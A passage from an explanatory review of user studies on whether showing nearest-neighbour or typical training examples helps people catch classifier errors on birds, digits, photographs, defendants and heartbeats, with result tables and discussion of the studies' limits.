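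One group saw only the label and the confidence when deciding. Another also saw up to five nearest neighbours from the predicted class. Two more groups saw neighbours that a program had selected by comparing small regions of the images, with boxes around the five best-matching pairs of regions. The table gives the results for birds, with about 60 people in each group.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Correct overall |
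|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Matched regions, method A | 50% | 85% | 67.6% |
| Matched regions, method B | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

(The 96% and the 50% follow from the other figures in their rows, because half the labels were wrong.)

The nearest neighbours made people more willing to say yes, whether the label was right or wrong. That is a bad result if the purpose is to catch errors, but it also means fewer false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and people behave as they did in the study. With confidence alone, they would catch 41 errors and reject 91 right labels. With nearest neighbours, they would catch 33 errors and reject only about 33 right labels. With the better of the two region methods, they would catch 53 and reject 126. Which is best depends on how much a missed error costs compared with a false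 alarm. (People may also become less vigilant when errors are rarer than in the study.)

Most of the benefit came from the boxes, which showed the parts that the program had compared. Other groups saw the neighbours from the region methods without the boxes, and their overall accuracy was 64.1% and 65.7%, about the same as with confidence alone, so choosing different neighbours did little by itself.

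On everyday photographs, people did best when they saw only the model's confidence. Their overall accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 75.8% with nearest neighbours and 77% to 79% with matched regions. They were also best at spotting wrong labels with confidence alone. Most people can already recognise the objects in ImageNet, so they had less to learn from the neighbours, which could still mislead them.

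The comparison has some weaknesses. The groups saw different photographs, labelled by different classifiers, so some sets may have been easier. The confidence score was softmax confidence for the group without neighbours, but for the others it was the share of the 20 closest training images that had the predicted label. Before every decision, all participants also saw typical images of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for birds. The study therefore measures what nearest neighbours add to typical examples and a confidence score, and it can't show how people would do with the score alone.

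Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the labels would be if the program kept its most confident ones and left the rest to people. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% when people saw no neighbours, and from 86.0% to 87.2% when they saw nearest neighbours. On birds, it made almost no difference without neighbours and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points with them. Dividing the cases by confidence therefore worked at least as well without nearest neighbours as with them.

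### Close neighbours can hide an error

If a network mistakes one species for another, the nearest neighbours from the predicted species will be the birds that look most like the one in the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is why their participants accepted so many wrong labels. In one example, the classifier mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw matched regions with method B rejected it.

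A network can also base similarity on different features than a viewer would. One classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute because the training photographs of parachutes had similar clouds and blue sky. The neighbours expose this mistake because anyone can see that an ibex is not a parachute. A mistake would be much harder to see if two chest X-rays were neighbours only because they came from the same scanner.

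One remedy is to show typical members of the predicted class instead of the closest ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, built a program that does this for handwritten digits. It makes an average image of each class by taking the median of every pixel, finds the parts of the image that matter most for recognising that class, and picks the three training images closest to the average in those parts.

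The new input affects the formula's ranking only through its predicted class, so two very different images that the network labels as the same digit could get the same three examples. These examples work more like prototypes than neighbours, and their distance from the average image does not indicate how unusual the input is.

Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 native English speakers, using digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants saw 36 predictions, half of them wrong, with either typical examples or ordinary nearest neighbours. They rated their agreement with each prediction from 1 to 5.

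| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average agreement with wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgments, all predictions | 65% | 70% |
| Average time per prediction | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong predictions but not noticeably more sceptical of right ones. These examples were also further from the input than the nearest neighbours (an average distance of 6.9 against 4.9), which probably made the mismatch easier to see. The gain is modest, and because every participant saw examples of some kind, we can't tell from this study whether either kind is better than none.

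The method may also work better for digits than for diseases. Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier study of chest X-rays in which examples helped physicians understand a model's results, but training examples from the predicted class could be confusing when that class varied a lot.

### When examples change how an error looks

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the clearest evidence that examples can lead people to judge an error less harshly. Participants assessed a network's readings of ordinary handwritten digits, with or without seeing similar training images. Kenny and colleagues varied the share of wrong readings from 3% to 60%.

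The examples had no clear effect on how people judged correct readings, but they made wrong readings seem less incorrect. People still recognised these readings as errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. The two papers probably share some data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Suppose the network reads a badly written 9 as a 4. Three training images of similar 4s could make the mistake look understandable, even to someone who knows that the digit is a 9. This would help a developer who wants to know why the network failed. But it would also make viewers less likely to suspect an error, which is the opposite of what a warning should do, and it could do more harm when they are less sure of the right answer.

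Examples can even affect how people see the input. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label sports photographs as baseball-related. Participants judged three rounds of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the last two rounds, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

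By the final round, the group with neighbours predicted an average of 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the other group. The neighbours helped, but only enough to put people just above the score they would have got by assuming the classifier was always right. It was right on 14 photographs in each round, so that assumption would have scored 14.

Participants also judged for themselves whether each photograph was about baseball. Without neighbours, they were right about 98% of the time. In the group with neighbours, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first round to 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But if a hospital relies on a doctor as an independent check, it may be safer for the doctor to form an opinion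 before seeing the examples.

### Viewers who don't know the subject

People can notice that an example doesn't fit only if they know which differences matter. Ford and Keane tested this in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022) by showing the same 96 English speakers both ordinary digits and Kannada digits. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name. They then rated 21 predictions, nine of them wrong, each shown with three nearest neighbours.

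| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong predictions, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

(The percentages appear to leave out predictions that people rated in the middle of the scale.)

Participants missed more than half of the errors on Kannada digits, yet they rated the examples for those errors as at least as helpful as the ones for ordinary digits. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong prediction in either script, so they did not seem to realise that the harder task needed more care. A person who has read ordinary digits since childhood knows that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, while someone new to Kannada can see that two symbols differ but can't tell whether the difference is just handwriting or makes them different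 numbers.

Both networks had learned the script they were reading, so it was unfamiliar only to the people. The same problem would arise if a general practitioner used a model designed for radiologists. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't establish this because it had no group without examples. People might have caught even fewer than 43% without the examples.

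### Trust in general

Examples had little effect on how much people trusted a system overall. Kenny and colleagues found that examples did not raise trust, while frequent errors lowered it. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports that trust began to fall at an error rate of about 4%. In 2022, Ford and Keane found no significant difference in trust between the two scripts, and in 2025 they found none between typical examples and nearest neighbours.

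Ford and Keane suggest it may be an advantage that their typical examples helped people find errors without making them trust an unfamiliar system more. But a questionnaire about trust is a poor way to test a warning, because people in their 2022 study caught far fewer errors in Kannada yet reported about the same trust. And if trust falls only after people see a run of errors, it falls too late to help the first patients, and people then distrust the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

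### Recognising an unfamiliar input

None of these experiments directly measured whether people can recognise an input from outside the training data. The digits, birds and everyday photographs came from the same collections as the networks' training images. Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifiers on sketches and artworks but didn't show those images to participants. A result such as "33% of wrong labels rejected" therefore describes errors on images like those used in training.

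Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people cases unlike a program's training data, with 1,296 participants for each of three tasks. In the first task, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The programs for these tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. In the third task, participants identified a person's profession from a short biography. That program was trained on longer biographies, and the shortest ones were the unfamiliar cases.

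The table gives the accuracy of the programs and of people who worked without any help.

| Task | Program, familiar | Program, unfamiliar | People, familiar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The programs were less accurate on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, which gave people a chance to correct them. But people helped by a program never did significantly better than the program alone. The gap between them was smaller on unfamiliar cases, largely because the program was less accurate there.

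A more promising result is that in the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with fewer of the program's wrong predictions when the cases were unfamiliar, which could mean they sensed something was wrong. However, three of the six groups made their decisions without seeing the program's prediction, so their "agreement" only means they happened to give the same answer. On biographies, people agreed with the program more often when the cases were unfamiliar.

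The explanations in this study highlighted features, and some participants could change those features to see how the prediction changed. This interactive version made people more likely to call the program useful, but it didn't make them more accurate. It also seems to have drawn their attention towards age and race. No participants saw similar past cases, so the study didn't test whether examples would have done better.

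The closest evidence on examples comes from the heartbeat study by Suresh and colleagues. Only 2.7% of the training beats were supraventricular ectopic, and some new beats of this type had too few similar training beats to fill the list of neighbours. The physicians and students could see that the neighbours looked wrong, and they were puzzled. But according to the paper, they did not consider that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind. They understood this when the researchers explained it after the session.

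Even an expert who notices a mismatch may not draw the right conclusion. Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users in advance what the training data contain and how gaps in the data affect the neighbours. A doctor who knows that a type of beat is rare in the training data then has at least one possible explanation when the neighbours look odd.

The interface could also have given a more direct hint by showing how far away the neighbours were, but it only listed them in order of similarity. The designers had considered showing the distances and decided against it, partly because a distance in the network's embedding means nothing to a physician. A percentile would be easier to understand. The display could show, for example, that only 2% of familiar beats have neighbours as distant as these.
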